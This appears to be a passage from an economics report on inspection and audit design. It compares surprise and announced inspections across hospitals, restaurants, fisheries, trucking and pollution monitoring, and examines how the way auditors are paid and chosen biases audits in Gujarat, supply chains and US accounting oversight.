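Random visits have the greatest advantage when compliance is short-lived. As the auditee's state changes faster, the cost of enforcing compliance with fixed visits grows without limit, because the auditee has time to correct a violation unless the next visit is imminent. With random visits, the cost falls towards a fixed level. This result makes the simple argument about window dressing more precise.

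One way to make random visits credible would be to use von Stengel's roulette wheel, whose odds both sides can verify. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two others. The first is to have one body choose the dates and another pay for the visits, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the national regulator schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The second, for an inspector with many auditees, is to visit a fixed share of them in every period and publish the results, so that everyone can count the visits but no auditee knows when its turn will come.

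The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Model | What an inspection reveals | Can the inspector commit? | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues, inspector wants effort | Current quality | Yes | Random |
| Varas and colleagues, inspector wants information | Current quality | Yes | Fixed |
| Ball and Knoepfle, work produces breakthroughs | Any past shirking | Yes | Fixed |
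| Ball and Knoepfle, work prevents breakdowns | Any past shirking | Yes | Random |
| Achim and Knoepfle | Whether the auditee complies now | No | Fixed |
| Achim and Knoepfle, with commitment | Whether the auditee complies now | Yes | Random |

An agency therefore needs a particular reason to prefer fixed dates when the auditee can quickly undo a violation. It might mainly want information, or auditees might not believe that it will carry out surprise visits. The models also assume that the agency can conduct enough inspections to keep every auditee compliant. Many agencies cannot, so they have to decide whom to deter.

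### Announcing part of the plan

Suppose an agency has ten sites to watch and can make two inspections a year. A site gains 10 by breaking the rules, the penalty is 40, and an inspection always finds a violation. If the agency picks two sites at random, each site has a 20% chance of being inspected, so the expected penalty for a violation is 8. This is less than the gain of 10, so no site complies.

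The agency could instead announce that both inspections will fall within a named group of eight sites, without saying which two. Each site in the group now has a 25% chance of a visit and an expected penalty of 10, which is just enough to deter it. Those eight sites comply, and the other two violate because they know they won't be inspected. If the penalty were 60, choosing from all ten sites would give each an expected penalty of 12 and all ten would comply, so naming a group would only reduce compliance.

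*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) argues that traffic police should announce where they are when there are few of them, because this at least stops speeding on those roads. Secrecy works better when there are many police, or when the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools, and the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), concludes that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what a test requires, because a vague threat of being tested on everything is too weak to make them study.

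*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops a more general theory. In its example, 50 out of 100 people would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two types apart. If they check people at random, nobody is certain to be caught, and all 50 potential criminals commit crimes. Now suppose that half of each type have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes then commit crimes. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, and the policy works because it concentrates the threat on a group that knows about it.

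Whether such a crackdown helps depends on how people respond to more scrutiny. If each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should spread their checks evenly. If a little scrutiny deters almost nobody but a lot deters many, they should concentrate their checks on one group. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that dividing people into more than two groups brings no further gain. They also showed that Lazear's policy of leaving the second group unchecked is often not the best one, because occasional checks may deter some of its members.

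People must also be unable to move between the groups. Nobody can change eye colour to avoid a check, but a company with several factories could move its dirtiest work to one the agency has not named.

Belgian police used a policy of this kind against speeding. They announced the section of motorway and the six-hour period they would monitor, but kept secret the radar's exact location, the direction it covered and when in that period it would run. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed the records from Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003. On one major motorway, an announcement raised a driver's chance of being monitored from about 2% to 24%. About 5% of vehicles were speeding without an announcement, and estimates that adjust for traffic and the time of year imply that an announcement cut this share by 8% to 10%. On a smaller road, the reduction was only 2% to 4%. These effects are small for such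 a large increase in monitoring, though we can't tell from the radar records how many drivers had heard the announcement.

### Secrecy about the date, the place and the content

The Belgian police kept some details secret and published others, and a safety inspector can do the same. If an auditee doesn't know the date, it can't comply only for the visit. If it doesn't know the place, it can't clean up only the site, or the part of a site, that the inspector will see. If it doesn't know which records the inspector will read and which tests they will run, it can't prepare only for those.

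An inspector can often announce one part of a check and keep another part secret. If an auditor announces a visit to the factory for Monday but chooses 30 of the 5,000 maintenance records only on arrival, the manager can arrange for the right engineer to be there but cannot know which records need to be in order. This works well if falsifying all the records would take longer than the notice period. It doesn't show whether the filter was running on Sunday night. A manager who knows the date can switch the filter on for the visit, and only a secret date protects against that.

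When the content of a check is secret, a manager who does not know what the rules require may spend money on the wrong precautions. An agency can avoid this by publishing the full standard and keeping secret only the sample it will check, as a teacher might publish the syllabus but not the exam questions.

An agency may also want to hide why it chooses some auditees over others. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) describes how New York City used data to find buildings that landlords had illegally divided into smaller flats. Before that, when inspectors followed up the most serious complaints, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. The figure rose to more than 70% once the city used data to choose the buildings.

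Checks that find more violations do not necessarily deter more of them. In Che and colleagues' model, the risk of violations changes over time, and the inspector learns about it only by checking. An inspector who considers only the immediate risk stops checking when it looks low, and so misses later increases. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data altogether. An inspector who also values new data keeps checking when the risk looks low, and these extra checks reduce violations.

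The benefit disappears if auditees can see the inspector's record of past detections, because they can then work out how suspicious the inspector is at any moment and adjust their behaviour. Keeping that record from them conflicts with the advice to publish every audit so that auditees can see the inspector is active. Publishing results after a delay might partly serve both aims, since auditees would still see that visits happen but would find it harder to predict where the next one is likely.

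### What surprise costs

An inspector who arrives without warning may find that the only engineer who understands the filter is on holiday, or that the maintenance records are at another office. The visit can interrupt production and take the staff who accompany the inspector away from their normal work. At a dangerous site, an unexpected visitor may need protective equipment and an escort, or may have to wait until the staff can safely stop a process. If the owner refuses entry, the inspector may need a court order, and the auditee will have been warned by the time the inspector gets one.

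These problems lower the detection rate. In the earlier example with a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a detection rate of 50%, the inspector had to visit 20% of factories a year. If a quarter of surprise visits achieve nothing because a person or document is missing, the detection rate falls to 37.5% and the inspector has to visit about 27%. Surprise inspections may still require fewer visits than announced ones, which would detect almost nothing if every manager switched on the filter in time.

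The law sometimes makes exceptions for such problems. Ball and Knoepfle note that US workplace safety law prohibits advance notice of inspections except when the workplace needs to make special preparations. Another compromise is to give short notice, ideally long enough for the auditee to find the engineer and the records but too short for it to hide a violation. A day's notice might be right if the inspector is looking for a corroded filter that takes a week to replace.

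If someone has switched off a filter, no notice period is long enough for the engineer to reach the site but too short for the manager to hide the violation. The inspector can instead measure the gas in the chimney on a surprise visit, then return on an agreed date to go through the records with the engineer.

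## What happened when announced and unannounced checks were compared

If the models of inspection timing are right, a warning should matter most when the auditee can undo a violation quickly. Researchers have compared announced and unannounced checks in hospitals, restaurants, fish markets and trucking, and their results seem to conflict. Restaurants did worse when inspections were unannounced. Danish hospitals did about equally well with or without warning, and American trucking firms improved only when the regulator announced its checks.

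### Hospitals

More than 70 countries have hospital accreditation programmes, and surveyors usually visit on a date set 6 to 12 months ahead. Critics complain that hospitals spend too long preparing and then show surveyors something better than their usual practice. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) write in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* that politicians and regulators expect surprise visits to reveal risks more clearly and reduce the regulatory burden.

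*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surprise visits to Denmark's public hospitals reveal more than announced ones. Of the 30 hospitals invited, 23 took part, with 12 randomly assigned to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between the surveyors and its managers, and expected the surveyors two days before that. The surveyors came when expected to the announced group, but about three months early to the unannounced group. Teams of one doctor and one nurse spent two days rating departments on 113 indicators, producing 16,202 ratings.

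Surveyors recorded a shortcoming in 4.0% of ratings at hospitals they visited unannounced and 3.5% at hospitals that had notice. Unannounced visits found an estimated 0.6 percentage points more shortcomings, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. There was also no clear difference on the standards most critical to patient safety.

A null result means little if the trial was too small to find an effect. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise to double the rate of shortcomings from 5% to 10%, and calculated that they had a 98% chance of detecting such a difference. Statisticians call this chance the power of a trial. Here it depends on how similar the ratings within a hospital are, because 700 ratings from one well-run hospital contain much less information than 700 from different hospitals. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. With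 m ratings per hospital, the number of independent ratings that would give the same information is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ehlers and colleagues assumed that ρ would be 0.01, which would have made their ratings equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. It was actually 0.11, so the ratings were equivalent to only about 200. By a rough calculation, this gave the study less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

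The published confidence interval has a margin of 1.9 points on either side, which looks too narrow because a correlation of 0.11 would imply about 5. Ehlers and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the 23 hospitals 100 times and refitting their model, and 22 of those attempts failed. Even the published interval is consistent with a rate of 6.0% in unannounced checks and 3.5% in announced ones, or about 70% more shortcomings. The trial makes the expected 5-point difference unlikely if the interval is right, but it doesn't rule out a smaller difference that would still matter.

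A more serious weakness is that the hospitals had little to lose. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay secret and would not affect accreditation, so a hospital that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. The researchers could not confirm rumours that some hospitals had decided not to prepare. If the hospitals that knew the date didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

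In the trial, surveyors reported no trouble finding staff or records when they arrived unannounced, and hospital employees responded well to the visits.

Other countries have adopted surprise or short-notice visits anyway. Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a paper on this change, notes that the Danish trial did not examine how unannounced visits affect a hospital's safety culture. The main American accreditation body switched to unannounced visits in 2006, believing it was the "right thing to do". According to AcademyHealth, American hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness". This could mean that the hospitals are always in good order, or that their staff have learned what to say to a surveyor.

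### Restaurants

In 2010, the health department in Salt Lake Valley, Utah, randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and kept the rest on the usual surprise visits. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89% and the odds of a dirty equipment violation fell by 81%. If half of the restaurants had hygiene violations beforehand, that would mean about 10% had them afterward. The restaurants that still got surprise visits showed no significant change.

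These effects are large, but they come from comparing each group with its own past. Finding a significant change in only one group is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between the groups. The significant reductions were also in particular categories of violation, not in total violations. A restaurant can learn something lasting by preparing for an inspection, or it can just clean up for the day, so the result would be most valuable if it held up on later surprise visits.

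Los Angeles County doesn't announce its restaurant inspections, but some restaurants can anticipate them. When an inspector starts work at one counter in a food court, the staff at the other counters have time to tidy up. Makofske's study of surprise inspections, mentioned earlier, compared each outlet's inspections on days when the inspector checked only that outlet with those on days when the inspector also checked its neighbours. The sample covered 9,545 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018, at 1,913 outlets that shared a building with others and had received both kinds of visit.

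Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on days when they checked only one outlet, and 16.27% more of the most severe kind. That is about one extra severe violation for every 36 inspections. Makofske treats these figures as lower limits on the effect of warning, because the first outlet an inspector visits in a building gets no more warning than an outlet inspected alone.

The county did not choose at random which days had one inspection and which had several, so it might have sent inspectors to an outlet on its own because it had recently done badly. Makofske adjusted for each outlet's previous score, and the results barely changed. Inspector fatigue is harder to rule out. As noted earlier, Toffel and a co-author found that inspectors cite fewer violations with each successive visit of the day, which would also make outlets look better on days with several inspections.

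A later study in Las Vegas provides some evidence against the explanation that inspectors get tired. Makofske found that outlets sharing a building did worse when inspectors reached them first, and that violations staff could fix quickly accounted for the difference. If tiredness were the cause, inspectors would probably have missed other violations at the later outlets too.

### When surprise inspections stopped and started again

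The best evidence that restaurants and canteens clean up before announced inspections comes from the pandemic. In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, which it had to arrange in advance. It continued to make surprise visits to most other food outlets. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 outlets that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

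An inspector may see less on a video call than in person. To separate this from the effect of advance warning, Makofske looked at five violations that inspectors detect with a test, such as food stored at the wrong temperature. During a video inspection, the manager had to show the thermometer or test strip to the camera, so a violation should have been visible unless someone had fixed it before the call.

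Video inspections found 53% fewer of these five violations than the county would otherwise have expected. The decrease appeared almost entirely at the first video inspection and disappeared when surprise visits resumed. If the calls had taught managers better habits, as the county hoped, some of the improvement should have lasted. The manager held the thermometer and may have been able to steer the camera towards the best refrigerator, so some doubt remains.

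Inspectors found 39% fewer violations in total by video than they had before. But at the first surprise visit after the video period, they found 25% more than before it began. Makofske concludes that managers had relaxed because they no longer feared a surprise visit. By the second surprise visit, violations weighted by severity were close to their old level, as one would expect once managers knew that inspectors were back.

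Some outlets relaxed more than others. Among outlets in the higher risk categories, those with the worst results in 2018 had 46% more violations, weighted by severity, when surprise visits resumed. Outlets with a perfect record that year hardly changed.

Inspectors returning after a long absence may also have looked harder on the first visit, which would exaggerate the decline in compliance. Hospital and nursing home kitchens may have had unusual difficulties during the pandemic, although Makofske found no significant change in the tested violations at 116 inspections of these kitchens in the pandemic's first weeks.

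### Schedules that auditees can learn

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment run with the country's fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. Fish vendors travel in groups between street markets, selling at each on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of these groups to receive inspections and 23 to receive none. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

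Inspectors visited 39 of the inspected groups on a regular schedule, such as the same days and time every week, and 44 on varying days. The researchers also varied the frequency: 49 groups had one visit a week and 34 had more. To measure sales independently of the inspectors, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers and tried to buy hake, on about 900 visits.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake by 19 percentage points, compared with the change in markets that had neither inspections nor a publicity campaign about the ban. Predictable inspections reduced it by only 6 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

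Vendors inspected on a regular schedule could sell in the markets that inspectors didn't visit. They also learned to fool inspectors by hiding their hake in a cooler, or by putting it on ice and claiming to have bought it legally in August. Inspectors were lenient about supposedly frozen fish. By the end of the month, almost 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks.

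*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. But the shoppers came across hidden fish on only 3% to 4% of their visits to inspected areas, so this ratio is based on few cases.

Frequent inspections also appeared to work worse than infrequent ones, reducing sales by 7 points instead of 16. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learn more about how inspectors work from every visit. But the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and the experiment lasted only a month. In simulations of the researchers' model, frequent inspections eventually become more effective again, once vendors have learned all the tricks under either schedule. The evidence for varying the day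 of inspections is much stronger, and doing so added only about 10% to the agency's costs.

The Clean Air Act allows some air pollution monitors in the United States to take readings only every sixth day, on a schedule that everyone can know. As Makofske reports, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure pollution near these monitors on all days and found that it was 1.6% lower on the days they were running. Local governments were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on those days. When the authorities retired some of the monitors, pollution rose on the days they would have been running and changed little on the others.

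The satellites measured the air whether or not a monitor was on, so Zou's result doesn't depend on what the regulator detected. But 1.6% is an average for the air around a monitor, so it could reflect a small reduction by many polluters or a large one by a few. The satellite readings don't identify the polluters.

### Trucks that stay at home

Every year, the US trucking regulator runs four blitzes, which are short campaigns of intensive roadside inspections. It announces the dates of three of them months ahead. According to Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*, Balthrop and Scott studied nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016. Large firms improved at least 30 days before an announced blitz and were still doing better weeks afterwards. Unannounced blitzes changed neither compliance nor the number of trucks on the road.

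Some small operators responded to the announcements by taking time off. Trucknews reports that about 5% of single-truck operators stayed off the road, while a later account of the research, *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022), gives 14% to 16%. The average age of the trucks that inspectors saw also fell, which suggests that owners kept their older trucks at home.

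The improvements were small. Gordon reports that announcing a blitz on equipment reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over about two months, and announcing a blitz on drivers' working hours and similar rules reduced driver violations by 1.2% over two weeks. Part of the reduction during the blitz may come from poorly maintained trucks being kept off the road, which lowers the violation rate without any repairs. This can't easily explain the improvement in the weeks before and after, when those trucks would have been on the road.

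Balthrop and Scott favour announcing most blitzes because large firms do most of the driving. In 2016, the largest 1% of carriers drove 59% of the miles. These firms can't afford to park their fleets for three days, so the warning gives them a reason to make repairs. Gordon notes that four unannounced blitzes a year would catch more violations, but would be counterproductive if they led to more crashes or drove people out of the industry.

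Unsurprisingly, an unannounced blitz changes little, because it ends before most firms can respond. The result doesn't show that unannounced roadside inspections in general fail to deter violations, since those continue all year. Only one of the four annual blitzes was unannounced, so something else about it might explain the difference.

An older comparison shows how a difference in thoroughness can hide the effect of surprise. Lantz (1994), in *Evaluation of the Differences Between Spontaneous and Anticipated Roadside Inspections*, analysed 9,363 truck inspections in North Dakota in 1993. Inspectors ordered 27% of the trucks or drivers off the road at weigh stations, where drivers expect inspections, compared with 16% at temporary roadside sites, where they don't.

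But inspectors at weigh stations carried out a full inspection, including a look under the truck, 64% of the time. Roadside inspectors did so only 32% of the time, and in most cases checked only the driver. This difference in thoroughness accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Every inspection included the driver, and roadside inspectors ordered 7.9% of drivers off the road, compared with 7.2% at weigh stations, a difference small enough to be chance.

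### The US drug regulator's change of policy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in May 2025 that it would conduct more unannounced inspections at foreign factories that make food and medical products for Americans. Until then, foreign factories had received up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), and most unannounced inspections were at US factories.

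The agency's first reason was fairness. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Announces Stricter Unannounced Inspections for Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) that foreign companies had "enjoyed a double standard". The second was that advance notice can keep inspectors from seeing how a factory normally operates. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that an official from Congress's audit office had already told lawmakers that such notice gave foreign factories a chance to correct problems before inspectors arrived.

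The FDA also said it found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms often had weeks to prepare (Daily Intake, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, 2025). This suggests that many foreign factories have problems that they can't or don't fix in 12 weeks. It doesn't show how many more problems unannounced inspections would find, because foreign and American factories may differ in many other ways, including how the agency chooses which to inspect.

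An FDA pilot programme could provide a better comparison. It began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had covered 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In January 2025, four months before it announced the expansion, the FDA was still evaluating the interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. The complete results will show the effect of surprise only if the factories that received a warning were similar to those that didn't.

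The agency may also lack the staff to carry out the policy. In fiscal year 2023, it inspected 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug factories. GAO, Congress's audit office, found this was 36% fewer than in 2019, partly because the agency had fewer investigators. After further staff cuts, anonymous officials told reporters in 2025 that the inspection teams were struggling to keep up (Daily Intake).

### Why the results differ

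The table compares the conditions in each setting. The second column is a judgement about the main violations that each study covered.

| Setting | How quickly can the auditee comply? | Who measured compliance? | What happened with a warning or a predictable schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | Often slowly | Surveyors | No clear difference |
| Salt Lake Valley restaurants | Within hours | Inspectors | Fewer hygiene and equipment violations |
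| Los Angeles food outlets | Within minutes or hours | Inspectors | Fewer violations found |
| Maricopa County kitchens | Within hours | Inspectors, by video | 53% fewer of five tested violations |
| Chilean fish vendors | Immediately | Mystery shoppers | Inspections lost most of their effect |
| US air monitors | Within a day | Satellites | Slightly cleaner air on monitored days |
| US trucking | Within days or weeks | Inspectors | Large firms improved, some small ones stayed at home |

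How quickly violations can be hidden or corrected explains much of the pattern. A vendor can hide a fish in seconds, and a cook can correct a refrigerator's temperature before a scheduled call, but a hospital can't change how its departments work in an afternoon. How long compliance lasts also matters. A repaired brake stays repaired for a while after a blitz, whereas a driver has to obey the limits on working hours every day. This may be why announcements reduced maintenance violations for about two months but driver violations for only two weeks.

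Warnings may also work better when auditees don't know how to comply than when they don't want to. Restaurant staff who don't know how to clean a slicer properly may learn while preparing for an inspection. The Chilean vendors already knew about the ban, and a regular schedule only helped them predict when to hide the fish. The Salt Lake Valley results fit this explanation but don't show why the restaurants improved, and no study here tested the explanation directly.

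Announced checks look more successful than they are when auditees can leave or hide. Inspectors at an announced blitz never see the trucks that their owners keep off the road. Some Chilean vendors closed their stalls in the markets that inspectors regularly visited. Large trucking firms could not leave or hide without losing a lot of business, so the announcement pushed them to make repairs.

Differences in measurement also explain some of the apparent conflict. The Danish estimate of 0.6 percentage points is an increase of about 17% over the 3.5% rate at hospitals that knew the date, which is proportionally larger than the 7.75% increase in Los Angeles. The hospital study reported no significant difference because its estimate was too imprecise to show one, so the two results are compatible. The trucking study measured whether firms complied better in the weeks around a blitz, while the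 hospital trial measured only what surveyors found during the visit.

The best-supported conclusion is that auditees use a warning or a predictable schedule to avoid detection when they can comply quickly and temporarily. The evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Chile, satellite data, and three studies of kitchens, although Makofske carried out all three kitchen studies. The size of the effect varies too much for an estimate from one industry to be used for another.

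Several other conclusions each come from a single study. Only the Maricopa County study shows compliance getting worse between checks after surprise visits stopped, and only the trucking study shows large firms improving for weeks around an announced campaign. The evidence that frequent visits can backfire comes from the Chilean experiment, where the difference was not statistically significant. The Danish trial is the only one of these studies that randomised hospitals, and it doesn't show that surprise is useless when accreditation is at stake.

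A better trial would randomly assign auditees to an announced or a surprise inspection, with real penalties for both groups, and then inspect everyone by surprise a few months later. If the warned auditees did better than the others on the second inspection, preparing for the first had taught them something or led to lasting repairs. If they did better only on the first, they had improved only temporarily.

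## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of the inspectors in these comparisons had no financial reason to hide what they found, but a private auditor may have one. If the factory hires and pays the auditor, the manager may not need to conceal anything, because the auditor may find the filter switched off but report that it was running, or may never measure the gas at all.

### Why an auditor may gain from a favourable report

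Letting factories choose their auditors can bias audits even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors are more thorough than others, and a factory that breaks the rules benefits from hiring one who misses more violations. Less thorough auditors therefore get more work, which gives the others a reason to become less thorough too.

When a factory chooses and pays its own auditor, the two can agree on the conclusion in advance. The auditor can then skip the measurements and charge less than an honest competitor. Repeat business makes the temptation stronger, because an auditor who reports a violation may lose several years of fees.

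A factory can also get a favourable report from an auditor who writes nothing false. If the factory controls the scope, it can ask the auditor to review the filter's maintenance records and ignore the chimney. If it controls publication, it can commission several audits and release only the best one. If each audit independently has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, a violating factory that commissions three audits has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report.

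An auditor deciding whether to report falsely faces much the same calculation as a factory deciding whether to violate. Let s be the auditor's gain from a false report, b the chance that someone re-checks the report and exposes it, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Honesty pays when

b × L ≥ s

Suppose a false report is worth 10 to the auditor, 8 from repeat business and 2 from skipping measurements. If there is a 20% chance that a re-check exposes the false report, the auditor must stand to lose at least 50 to be deterred. If someone other than the factory picks the auditor each time, repeat business no longer depends on the report, so the gain from a false report falls to 2 and a loss of 10 is enough. But if nobody ever re-checks, no penalty will deter false reports.

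### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who must measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

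*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system, with the regulator's help, on a randomly selected half or so of 473 plants for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

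Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had stayed in the usual system. These checks had no consequences for the plants' auditors. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
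|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

About a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant under the usual system were really over the limit, compared with about one in twelve under the reformed system.

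Auditors in the usual system seem to have invented many of their readings. At 73% of plants, they reported particle levels in boiler smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously low. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

Plants in both groups knew when the auditor would come but not when a re-check would happen, so some of the gap between audit and re-check results could come from plants that cleaned up for the audit. But that can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the reformed system, where plants had at least as much reason to clean up. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the smaller gap either.

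About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was lower in the reformed group by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was lower by 0.30, while air pollution did not clearly differ. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the overall difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

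The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest auditing raised the detection rate for all plants, but most of the improvement came from the dirtiest ones, probably because only they were likely to face a large penalty. When the regulator itself found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

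Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor whose work isn't re-checked can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win clients. Random assignment, in turn, achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

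The timing suggests that paying auditors for accuracy affected what they reported. Under the reformed system, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system when the new pay began. However, the researchers also used each auditor's first-year readings to show how they would measure accuracy, and that feedback could have had its own effect.

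Auditors of the plants in the usual system had to be certified, could audit the same plant for only a limited number of consecutive years, and risked losing their licence. These rules did not keep them honest when hardly anyone checked their work.

### A smaller bias among factory auditors

Clothing and electronics brands often hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

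Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. But nobody assigned payers at random, so other differences between the audits might explain the result. Nobody re-checked the factories either, so the 8% is only the difference between two kinds of audit, and both may have missed many violations.

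All-male audit teams also reported about 5% fewer violations than all-female ones, and seven extra training courses were associated with roughly one more violation per audit. Changing who pays the auditor would therefore leave other causes of missed violations in place.

The bias looks much smaller than in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that, even when the factory paid for the audit, the brands usually decided which factories to audit and had reputations to protect.

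### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The following year, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Until then, audit firms had reviewed each other. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB examines a selection of each firm's audits. It does this every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and every three years for smaller firms.

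Investors seem to trust company accounts more as a result. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices react when profits differ from forecasts, since investors should react more to figures they believe. The reaction grew by almost 20% once inspections of the large auditors began, compared with foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Clients of small auditors showed a similar increase. The first inspections of small auditors were spread over three years, so other reforms of the period are an unlikely explanation. Gipper had held a research fellowship at the PCAOB and Leuz had advised it, but the PCAOB did not fund the study.

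Some evidence suggests that inspections improved the audits themselves, not only trust in them. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no visible difference before inspections began.

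Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm issued more negative opinions on its clients' controls. They point to the PCAOB's penalties and the damage to auditors' careers as reasons for the change. Pressure from clients probably did not cause it, since earlier research they cite found little sign of American companies leaving auditors after bad inspection reports.

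Clients also don't see everything that inspectors find. In its inspection report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) explains that the law bars it from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. This rewards firms for fixing problems but leaves clients and investors unaware of them in the meantime.

The PCAOB's recent results are hard to interpret. The PCAOB counts an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. It reported that the share of such audits across all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26% to 20% over the same period and then to 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). A later staff report found that quality had continued to improve across a broad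 range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

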